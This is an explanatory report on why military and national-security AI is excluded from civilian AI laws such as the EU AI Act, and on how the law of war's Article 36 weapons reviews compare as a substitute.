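# Why military AI may escape the safety review demanded of civilian systems

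## What it means to review an AI system before it is used

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require a developer to check certain systems before anyone sells or uses them. Many of these laws exclude military, defence or national security systems. International law provides for a separate legal review of new weapons, which the state that wants the weapon carries out. Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether that is a fair substitute, partly because they use the word "review" for several different activities.

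A hypothetical company in the European Union sells a vision model, software that marks the people and vehicles in camera images. A hospital buys it to see how full its car park is, a border police force uses it on watchtowers, and an army unit puts it in drones. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the EU AI Act), in force since 2024, treats these three sales of the same software differently.

The hospital's purchase probably requires no assessment under the Act's heavier rules. Those rules apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines largely by their purpose. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a list of worked examples, excludes cameras that only detect whether people are present from the high-risk class, because they do not identify anybody. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* also excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly changing how anyone manages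 the traffic. Neither list mentions car parks, so the conclusion about the hospital is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* counts surveillance towers and unmanned platforms as high-risk when they flag human presence so that border guards can respond. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and it can do this itself. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, biometric systems are currently the only high-risk use listed in the Act for which outside assessment bodies have a role. The amendment also postponed the duties for border systems to 2 December 2027.

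The EU AI Act does not require a conformity assessment for the army's drones, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its member states to determine whether using armed drones would break international law. It is less clear that anyone must review drones used only for surveillance.

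### From supply software to autonomous weapons

"Military AI" covers much more than weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. Its *Frequently asked questions* lists weapons, decision-support software, logistics, surveillance, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. The invented vision model could do several of these jobs.

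In a supply depot, an AI system might count trucks and report which ones are missing. An error there wastes a few hours of someone's time or, at worst, leaves a unit short of fuel.

The model could instead pick out vehicles in a drone feed and rank them for an intelligence officer. That would make it a decision-support system, software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or actions for a human to decide on. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of Gospel, an Israeli system that combines data to identify buildings and other structures as possible military targets. Human analysts vet its suggestions, and senior intelligence officers make the final choice. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI decision support as "fully integrated" into current conflicts, where armed forces use it to plan attacks, find targets and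 assess the damage afterwards.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors measure things like heat, shape or movement, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of tank. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Such a weapon does not need AI, and the ICRC's definition covers even landmines, as a crude example. Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and a human operator can usually intervene. The ICRC worries that armed forces are loosening those limits.

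The last two categories differ in whether a person has to act between the model's output and the strike, and the vision model could serve in either. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, recommends that policy on decision support draw on the longer debate about autonomous weapons, particularly on human oversight, but warns that decision support also raises problems of its own that the debate has barely explored.

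### Why a learned system is hard to check

Engineers train a vision model by giving it a large collection of labelled images. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model's labels mostly match the ones supplied. An inspector who opens the finished model finds these numbers but no readable rule for what a truck looks like. This opacity is an obstacle for lawyers. Buchan points out that a weapon may have an excellent test record in telling combatants from civilians, but without a technical explanation for that record, "such compliance may be more luck than judgement". The ICRC goes further and considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature, and so already unlawful, if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It also acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law places on autonomous weapons.

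Training data causes a second problem. If the company collected its images in European cities, they may include very few farm trucks piled with furniture, which is how a fleeing family might travel. Any prediction of how the model will respond to such a truck is then largely a guess.

Even good data and an honest test can mislead once conditions change. Suppose the army uses the model to sort vehicles into military and civilian, and it gets 98 per cent of each kind right. In a test with 500 of each, it labels 490 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones as military, so nearly every "military" label is correct. On a road where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are military, it will label about 10 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones as military. Two in three of those labels are wrong, even though the model is as accurate as before. Reviewers therefore need to know what traffic the army expects before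 they can judge the model by its 98 per cent accuracy.

In war, enemies can also try to make the system fail by feeding false signals to its sensors, hacking its software or disguising objects. Buchan mentions altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. For such reasons, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

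Updates also complicate review, because an approval covers the version that the reviewer saw. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an article by the researcher Netta Goussac and the law professor Rain Liivoja, compares buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier has to keep changing the product to keep it safe and useful. The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change, including one that the system learns for itself, affects how an autonomous weapon selects or attacks targets. Buchan would also require a new review after a material change, but rejects the continuous review that some states and scholars favour. In his view, a drone made lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but defensive cyber software that gains the ability to hack back does. Retraining the vision model on new images is harder to classify,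 because it might change nothing important or might change how the model treats farm trucks, and someone has to test it to find out.

Civilian regulators face most of the same difficulties. The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems are meant to address the risks of bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency.

### Testing, legal review and outside approval

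Technical testing, usually done by engineers, checks whether a system works as its makers intend in the conditions it is meant for. It produces results such as error rates and failure reports. Legal review assesses whether using the system would be lawful. Outside approval means someone independent of both the maker and the user must agree before the system is used. A system can have any one of these without the others.

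A model that finds 99 per cent of the people in a set of infrared images has done well in a technical test. A lawyer still has to ask what a weapon using that model will do when one of those people is wounded, because the law of war forbids attacking soldiers whose wounds have left them defenceless.

The lawyer cannot answer without the engineers. Buchan does not expect legal reviewers to be technologists, but does expect them to have a good grasp of the test results and of how the system was trained. The maker often holds that information, and Goussac and Liivoja report contractual and proprietary barriers to sharing it with the state. They describe the result of the review as legal advice. Advice that the expected use is unlawful should override every argument for going ahead, but if the use is lawful, officials still weigh technical, operational, policy or ethical advice before deciding.

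Outside approval is the rarest of the three in this field. Some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons while they were drafting Additional Protocol I, but the proposal got little support, and the treaty left the task to each state. Civilian law does not always require outside approval either, since the company in the example can assess its own border system.

### What the law of war asks of an attacker

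Lawyers judge an attack mainly by three duties, which also form much of the standard for assessing AI in a weapons review.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military targets. This is harder than recognising objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers. Similar trucks full of fleeing civilians may set it off. A civilian truck that carries troops to the front is a lawful target while it does so, and ordinarily stops being one afterwards, though it looks the same.

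Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, destroying a troop truck may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a crowded market.

Precautions are practical steps to reduce harm. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Where circumstances allow, the attacker must also warn civilians the attack may affect.

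These duties bind the people who use a system and not the system itself, as the ICRC told the United Nations in 2025. In the same submission, the ICRC accepted that well-designed decision support may help to avoid or reduce civilian harm. It argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon could make, across its whole area and running time, would be lawful. It adds that judging whether a person is a civilian depends on context that cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile. If that is right, no accuracy score, however high, can settle the legal question.

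### Five questions to ask of any review

Regulatory intensity is how demanding the checks on a sector are, and it depends on more than whether a law mentions review. A hospital, a border force and an army can be compared by asking five questions about each.

1. Is review compulsory before use? A legal duty differs from a policy that an organisation can rewrite, and a duty that starts in December 2027 protects nobody in 2026.
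2. Who does it? It may be the maker, the buyer or an independent body. The company assesses the border system in the example, while the state that wants the armed drone reviews the drone.
3. Against what standard? A reviewer might look for bias and poor accuracy, for breaches of the law of war, or simply for failure to meet the buyer's specification. A system can pass on one standard and fail on another.
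4. Who sees the result? Buchan notes that states tend to conduct weapons reviews in secret and often classify them, which breeds doubt about whether the reviews are rigorous or happen at all.
5. What follows if the system fails, either in the review or later in use? A weapons reviewer may confine a system to defence or to predictable surroundings, insist on direct human control, or keep it off the battlefield. On the civilian side, the EU's AI Office can fine the provider of a system under its supervision and withdraw or recall the system from the market.

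Defenders of the military exclusions argue that the law of war is the proper standard for military systems and that weapons review already applies it. Critics argue that the exclusions are dangerous because systems that can help to kill people may escape checks that the law requires of much less dangerous ones. A third camp argues that a state is justified in reviewing its own systems more lightly when its adversaries field new ones quickly.

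## What the exclusions in AI laws say

The three camps are arguing over a few sentences of legislation, and small differences in wording determine how much is excluded from civilian law. Some of these sentences exclude AI used for a certain purpose, while others exclude an institution or a type of computer system. Very few specify a check that must be done instead.

### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

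Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems insofar as companies sell them, or anyone uses them, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

The phrase "where and in so far" makes the exclusion depend on how the software is used. The company with the vision model will have to assess it for the border force, but the army can still use the same model outside the Act.

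The article lists three activities: placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. This matters to suppliers because, if the article mentioned only use, a defence contractor might still have to assess a system that its sole customer, the army, could operate freely.

The words "with or without modification" mean that the exclusion also covers civilian products an army uses unchanged. If soldiers installed the hospital's car-park software at a base, the Act would not apply to their use of it there.

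The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. A provider that markets a system for both an excluded purpose and a civilian or policing one must comply with the Act, and so must anyone who moves a military system into civilian use.

The phrase about entities means the exclusion applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries. Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for the excluded purposes. An intelligence service could therefore buy analysis from a system running abroad without the law applying to that system.

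The Act does not define "military", "defence" or "national security". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an advocacy group in The Hague, looked for a definition of "military purposes" while the Act was still a draft. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* lists the uses of "military" in the Treaty on European Union, which include military assets, advice, capabilities and expenditure, and finds no definition among them. ECNL asked whether troops using face and emotion recognition on an EU peacekeeping mission have a military purpose, and whether the answer changes if the mission's civilian staff run the software. The final article added "defence" but did not settle either question.

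Systems that meet the conditions fall outside the whole Act, including its bans on certain practices. ECNL warned that governments could revive banned systems, such as live face recognition in public places, by invoking national security. For now, the exclusion from the bans matters more than the rest, because the bans have applied since February 2025, while the postponed duties for systems like the border force's watchtowers have yet to start.

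The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act changed other parts of Article 2 but not the military exclusion. A new paragraph allows the European Commission to relax the Act's requirements for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The Commission may do this only if those rules protect people at least as well as the requirement it relaxes and overall protection does not fall. It has until August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned. The military exclusion applies without any similar comparison of protections.

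### The reasons the legislators gave

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the provisions and help courts interpret them but create no duties. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion partly by Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence systems, it also cites the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI involved in the use of lethal force and other military activities. For national security systems, it also cites the operational needs of national security work and the "specific national rules" that govern it.

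If the treaty argument is right, the EU has no power to legislate on national security and has to leave it to its members, even where their own checks are poor. The other argument is that international law suits the subject better, which depends on how good its rules are. The recital applies this argument to "other AI systems" in military activities as well as to lethal force. That would include the supply depot's truck-counting software, which the law of war has little to do with. Neither the article nor the recital mentions Article 36 or requires any other review in place of the civilian one.

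Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, found a plausible national substitute for the AI Act in the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017. That law requires the intelligence and security services to attend to the accuracy, completeness and quality of their data, and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. The scholars think these duties may be the same as, or close to, the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and reliability, in which case a second set of rules would add little.

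The scholars doubt that the Dutch case can stand for the whole EU, since some member states have faced challenges over how their intelligence services behave. They describe an AI tool that searches public sources and flags the wrong person to an analyst. The intelligence service then obtains a warrant and builds a profile, and in the worst case prosecutors charge an innocent person. Whether anyone tests such a tool before it is used depends on the country. The recital's reference to national rules therefore relies on an assumption about 27 legal systems, although the scholars' evidence covers only the Dutch one.

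Constantino and van der Linden also dispute that the treaty left the legislators no choice, citing a 2020 national security ruling by the EU's highest court. They accept that the Hague and Geneva treaties contain rules that would apply to military AI, but object that these rules are enforced years after the harm, if at all.

### How national security entered the text

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had a narrower exclusion, for AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital limited it further, to uses under the exclusive remit of the EU's common foreign and security policy. The exclusion did not mention intelligence services or other national security bodies.

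In late 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. Its draft of 29 November, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), came seven months after the Commission proposed the Act. The draft added national security to Article 2(3) and deleted the reference to the common foreign and security policy. It also introduced the argument that international law is the more appropriate framework, which remains almost word for word in the final recital. The covering note describes these changes as a clarification of the Act's scope. Eighteen governments had sent written comments on the early articles, but the note does not identify which governments wanted the change.

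ECNL responded with a counter-amendment, which seven other organisations endorsed, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. It kept an exclusion for military operations under the common foreign and security policy, and added references to the law of war and human rights law. The groups opposed a blanket exclusion for national security. They wanted governments to justify each use of AI for national security as necessary and proportionate, without prejudice to other EU law.

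They mainly argued that the Act's requirements are very basic, and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure and works as specified. In their view, waiving them risked putting unreliable software into the most sensitive settings. They also argued that nobody can tell in advance which technology is exclusively for national security, and pointed to Pegasus, spyware sold for that purpose that police forces allegedly also used. ECNL had also asked whether the Act would cover a company that develops a military system on its own initiative, hoping to sell it to governments. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" now suggests that it does not, if the company offers the system only for military use.

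France held the presidency next and produced the first complete draft in June 2022. The Czech presidency then wrote several more versions. The last, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), excluded national security, defence and military purposes. The member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on 18 November 2022 to send it to ministers, who adopted it in December. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exclusion to the wishes of "a number of Member States".

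*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the journalism group Investigate Europe, draws on more than 100 leaked documents from meetings of EU member states' ambassadors. According to the minutes of 18 November, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting.

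The Council's papers support a more modest claim than the article's claim that France was the strategist behind the change. The national security exclusion had been in the draft for a year by then, and the French representative spoke of maintaining it. France may also have asked for it earlier, but the quoted documents do not show that.

Opposition continued while the Council negotiated with the European Parliament in 2023. In September, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) of a "huge regulatory gap" if both the AI Act and the Council of Europe's planned treaty excluded military, defence and national security systems. EUobserver's opinion article *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'* argues that national security has no agreed definition and that any exclusion based on it is open to abuse.

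Negotiators settled the article late in those talks. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to a proposed EU regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. Governments had proposed a nearly identical clause for that regulation in 2021, in response to the 2020 court ruling. The regulation stalled, and the clause reappeared in the AI Act. A source on the Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

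The final article excludes more purposes than the Commission's proposal did and states explicitly that private companies benefit from the exclusion. It may be narrower in one respect, because the exclusion now depends on how a system is used. The proposal excluded any system "developed" exclusively for military purposes, which could be read to exempt that system even after a police force had acquired it. The recital to the final Act confirms that the Act applies once a system is used outside the excluded purposes.

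Lawyers differ about how much the exclusion will change in practice. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer interviewed by Maggiore and colleagues, expects little effect because national constitutions protect fundamental rights whether or not the AI Act applies. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied that constitutional oversight mostly begins after a violation. Ekker's point means that excluded uses are not automatically permitted, but constitutional protection does not replace the assessment before use that the Act would have added.

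### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 sets different terms for national security and national defence, in separate paragraphs.

A state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though it may choose to. This exemption comes with the understanding that such activities will respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's democratic institutions and processes.

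The paragraph on defence reads, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It includes no understanding about human rights and no option to apply the treaty anyway. The exclusion largely follows from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps national defence out of the organisation's remit in almost the same words. It is therefore little evidence of what the negotiators thought of military AI.

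The negotiators did bargain over national security. Constantino and van der Linden describe a draft of December 2023 that would have excluded only the protection of "essential" national security interests, and an earlier alternative that left the choice to each state. The final text dropped the word "essential". In Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou finds this wider exclusion hard to justify, because the Council of Europe's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does not exclude national security at all. She adds that EU states remain liable under that convention if their AI systems violate human rights. This liability replaces some of the lost protection, since a person whom an intelligence service has wrongly profiled may be able to bring a case, but the state need not have tested the software first.

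### South Korea, Canada, Brazil and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the EU's approach. Article 4 excludes AI that serves only national defence or national security purposes, and "only" has the same effect as "exclusively" in the EU's AI Act. A presidential decree sets the details, so the government can change what the exclusion covers without returning to the legislature. The article does not require any other review of the excluded systems.

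This exclusion exempts systems from existing duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of civilian rules, counted five binding provisions on assessing large-scale risks in Korea, three in Brazil, and one each in the EU and Australia.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the country's signals intelligence agency. Ministers could have extended the exclusion to other federal or provincial bodies by regulation. The exclusion depended on who controlled the system, regardless of why it was used. It would have covered payroll software run for the defence minister, but might not have covered targeting software that a Canadian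 company sold to a foreign army. The bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

The version of Brazil's AI bill that the Senate approved in December 2024 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence. It has no equally broad exclusion for national security, so the law would still cover AI used in policing and most domestic surveillance. The bill was still pending on 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting data.

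Japan's AI promotion law of 2025 has no defence exclusion, and adding one would change little. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found that Japan had guidance in all four of the areas they studied but binding rules in none. Japanese defence contractors and hospital suppliers therefore face much the same very light demands under general AI law. The effect of an exclusion depends on what the law requires as well as on how broad the exclusion is.

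### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act, but the White House sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system.

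A statute defines that term by function. It includes computer systems used for intelligence, for the command and control of military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also includes systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except routine administrative and business applications such as payroll, finance and logistics. The truck-counting software would therefore probably stay under the ordinary federal rules in an American supply depot. In Europe, the AI Act would exclude it if it were sold only to the army.

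President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, was meant to cover what the ordinary rules left out. An accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI in national security systems. For other high-impact uses, it required agencies to assess risks and test systems, though senior officials could grant waivers. None of the other exclusions compared here came with as direct a replacement for the civilian checks. But this replacement was executive policy, so a later president could withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

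In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum. In a second order, he directed officials to review everything done under the revoked one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his administration's policy. Neither of his orders cancelled the memorandum by name, so its future depended on the review. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 did not depend on the revoked order.

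The Colorado AI Act, as signed in 2024, excludes work under a contract with the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce or NASA. The exclusion does not apply to high-risk systems that help decide who gets a job or a home. A contractor using such a system to screen job applicants for the Pentagon would therefore still have had to comply. The Act would not have covered targeting software even without the exclusion, because it regulates decisions about matters such as employment, credit, housing and health care. In 2025, Colorado's legislators postponed the date the Act takes effect.

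California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exclusion for defence contractors. It requires developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer that supplies a model to the Pentagon is therefore still subject to the law, but its published plan need not cover harm that the Pentagon lawfully causes with the model.

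The table compares these provisions. Its last column lists only substitutes named in the text or in an official companion document, so it omits duties that apply independently, such as those under Article 36.

| Instrument | Wording of the exclusion | Breadth | Named substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3); in force, wording unchanged in 2026 | Systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Wide: public bodies and private suppliers, and all parts of the Act | No required review; the recital refers to international law and national rules |
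| Council of Europe convention, national security; opened for signature 2024 | A state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty | Wide but optional for each state | Compliance with international law, including human rights law |
| Council of Europe convention, national defence | Defence matters "do not fall within the scope" | Complete | None |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, Article 4; in force since January 2026 | AI solely for national defence or national security | Wide; a presidential decree sets the details | None in the article |
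| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act; lapsed January 2025 | Activities controlled by the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies | Depends on who controls the system, whatever its purpose | None in the exclusion |
| Brazil, Senate text of December 2024; pending in July 2026 | Systems solely for national defence | Narrower: no general exclusion for national security | None in the exclusion |
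| Japan, AI promotion law of 2025 | No exclusion | Not applicable; the law sets no penalties | Not applicable |
| United States, memorandum M-25-21; issued April 2025 | AI that is part of a national security system | Depends on function; many administrative systems stay inside | Framework of October 2024, placed under review in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act, as signed in 2024; start since postponed | Work under certain federal contracts, including defence | Does not extend to high-risk employment or housing systems | None in the exclusion |
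| California, Senate Bill 53; in force since January 2026 | Risks from lawful activity of the federal government | Narrow: the developer keeps its other duties | None in the exclusion |

### Why nobody can simply count the rules

Legislators publish the exclusions compared in this table. The rules for civilian systems are much harder to compare, as a survey by Schwab and colleagues shows. It covered nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced AI models, so the United States and China were left out. The researchers found 101 relevant official instruments on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in these instruments were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

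The researchers were unusually careful about recording that a country had no rule on a subject. Someone first had to complete a predefined search of the country's statutes, regulations and guidance, and an outside expert had to check the results. Because of these checks, the team could report South Africa's lack of rules in all four areas as a finding about the country.

They left out defence and national security altogether, even where an instrument dealt with general-purpose AI, because these fields often operate under separate legal regimes and through unpublished documents. A researcher who finds no military rule cannot tell whether the armed forces have none or have a classified one. Any count of defence rules would therefore be "systematically incomplete".

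Some military rules may be unpublished, so critics who compare dozens of civilian provisions with a handful of military ones may exaggerate the gap in regulation. But defenders of the exclusions who reply that the real rules are secret have offered no evidence that those rules exist, or that they require anyone to test a system before use.

Counting only the published military rules would introduce a different error, because the ranking would partly measure openness. Governments that release their directives would appear to regulate heavily, while those that classify them would appear not to regulate at all. Even for civilian rules, Schwab and colleagues warn that their counts measure the density of provisions rather than the strength of duties. They also recorded what the documents require but did not observe whether anyone complies.

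Schwab and colleagues report that exclusions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample", but they do not give a number. The exclusions could be counted, since they appear in public statutes.

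## The view that the law of war already provides the right review

Recital 24 calls international law the more appropriate framework for military AI. The best argument for that claim starts from the fact that armies buy missiles to kill people and destroy things, which can both be lawful in war. Product law, by contrast, exists to stop products from hurting people.

If the EU applied the AI Act to armed military drones as high-risk systems, their provider would have to identify and reduce their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An assessor would have to either count a drone's intended effect as its worst hazard or leave deaths out of the assessment. Neither approach would help tell a lawful strike from a war crime. The law of war has rules for that, including distinction and proportionality, so supporters of this view conclude that lawyers should judge weapons by those rules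 in a weapons review.

Many governments say they value legal reviews of weapons. In *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, Goussac and Liivoja (2026) found consistent support for them in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, at the international summits on responsible military AI, and in the working groups of a US-led political declaration on the subject. Israel has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan quotes an Israeli diplomat who called weapons review "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons. Sweden and the United States both set up formal review procedures in 1974, before the treaty was adopted.

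However, a government can support weapons review without supporting the exclusions, because it might want both kinds of check. Goussac and Liivoja describe weapons reviews as essential but insufficient.

### What Article 36 requires, and from whom

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine "whether its employment would ..." by the Protocol or by any other international law that binds that state.

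The words "some or all" mean that a reviewer can restrict a weapon's use as well as approve or reject it. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains that the article aims to prevent the use of weapons that would always be unlawful and to restrict the use of those that would be unlawful only in certain circumstances.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including every member of the EU, so Article 36 binds all the governments that benefit from the AI Act's exclusion. It does not bind the United States or Israel as treaty law.

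The duty might still bind states outside the Protocol as customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This is hard to establish because so few states remain outside the Protocol whose behaviour could show that the duty exists independently of it. Buchan notes that international courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom in itself. The argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat a rule, and he finds an earlier version of this one in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. That precedent looks weak, because in the passage that the ICRC's guide reprints, the parties only reserve the right to reach an understanding about future inventions and do not require each state to review its own weapons.

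Buchan sees two larger problems with treating Article 36 as customary law. Fewer than 20 states are known to carry out reviews at all. And the United States, one of the few states that do so without being bound by Article 36, says it acts from policy and does not regard the article as customary law. Scholars remain divided, according to Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). On this evidence, the case for customary status is weak.

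A better argument relies on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions themselves, in which states promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of war. The United States and Israel have both joined the conventions. The ICRC repeated in *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) that the duty to review new weapons also follows from this promise. Buchan agrees, as do Goussac and Liivoja, who argue that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations by fielding a system without checking whether anyone could use it lawfully.

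They differ about how far this duty extends. Buchan thinks it is narrower than Article 36, because it requires a review only before a weapon enters service and only against the law of war. Goussac and Liivoja stress that Article 1 is not limited to weapons or to the time before use. They think this makes it a more natural basis for reviewing software that is not obviously a weapon, or that changes after an army starts using it. Both sides are interpreting a very general promise. The United States and Israel carry out reviews without conceding that any treaty or custom obliges them to.

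### Who reviews, and what they review

Article 36 leaves the procedure to each state. The Netherlands set up a committee in 1978 and Belgium in 2002. In the US Army, lawyers in the National Security Law Division conduct the reviews, as the army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough explain in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Buchan thinks an ad hoc committee or a single official would also satisfy the treaty, and so might a commander in the field with a legal adviser. He doubts this last arrangement would work for complex AI, because a commander may lack the technical knowledge and be unable to reach the people who have it.

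A state that buys a weapon has to review it even if the seller vouches for it or another army has already approved it. The United Kingdom, for example, reviews equipment already in service with foreign forces. Sellers may exaggerate, and the buyer may plan to use the weapon in a way that nobody has considered. Weapons review is more demanding on this point than the EU's rules for border watchtowers, which let the provider assess the towers itself.

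The treaty does not define "weapon, means or method". Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. Sensors and software are part of the weapon if they are integral to it. He treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain of steps runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. Some governments also count software as a weapon if it disables a network or deletes data, even if it causes no physical damage.

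A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes Gospel and two other Israeli systems: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes. He considers it enough that all three help people find targets, even though officers make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate does not qualify. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones.

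Under these definitions, the hypothetical company's vision model needs a weapons review when it guides an armed drone or ranks vehicles as possible targets, but not when it counts trucks in a supply depot. If the company sells the model only to the army, the AI Act excludes all three uses, so the argument that another law provides the review holds only for the first two.

### When a weapon is new, and when the review starts

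A decades-old weapon can still be new to the state that buys it. Belgium's armed forces review everything "not yet in the Belgian arsenal", one of their officers said at a discussion that the ICRC summarised on its blog in 2016. They also review weapons they already own if a modification changes what the weapons do. The ICRC's guide also covers existing weapons whose legality may change because the state has joined a new treaty.

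Article 36 covers the "study" of a weapon, so the review starts at the earliest stage. Buchan expects a fairly light review while the state is only exploring an idea, then a more intensive one during development. The check before the weapon enters service can be shorter if earlier reviews went well. If a government develops surveillance software for its police and later decides it would be useful in war, the weapons review should start then.

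Article 36 binds states, so a company that develops a weapon at its own expense does not have to review it. According to Buchan, the duty to review arises once a state examines the product, perhaps because the company has applied for an export licence or the army is considering buying it. By then, the company may already have chosen the training data and built the model. The AI Act would have applied to the company earlier, since it requires providers to manage risks while they design a high-risk system.

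### Which law the reviewer applies

The reviewer first looks for a rule about the particular weapon, such as the treaties that prohibit chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If there is none, the reviewer applies the general rules, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or have effects that the user cannot limit as the law requires. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use. Soldiers can misuse almost any weapon, and the state does not have to foresee every way they might.

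If the existing rules do not cover the weapon, the ICRC's guide tells reviewers to consider "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause of 1899. The clause could matter greatly for AI, because some people object to any machine that selects a human being to kill, however accurate it is. Buchan does not think states' practice supports using the clause as a separate test. He would let reviewers use it only to interpret other rules, which would leave much less room for that objection.

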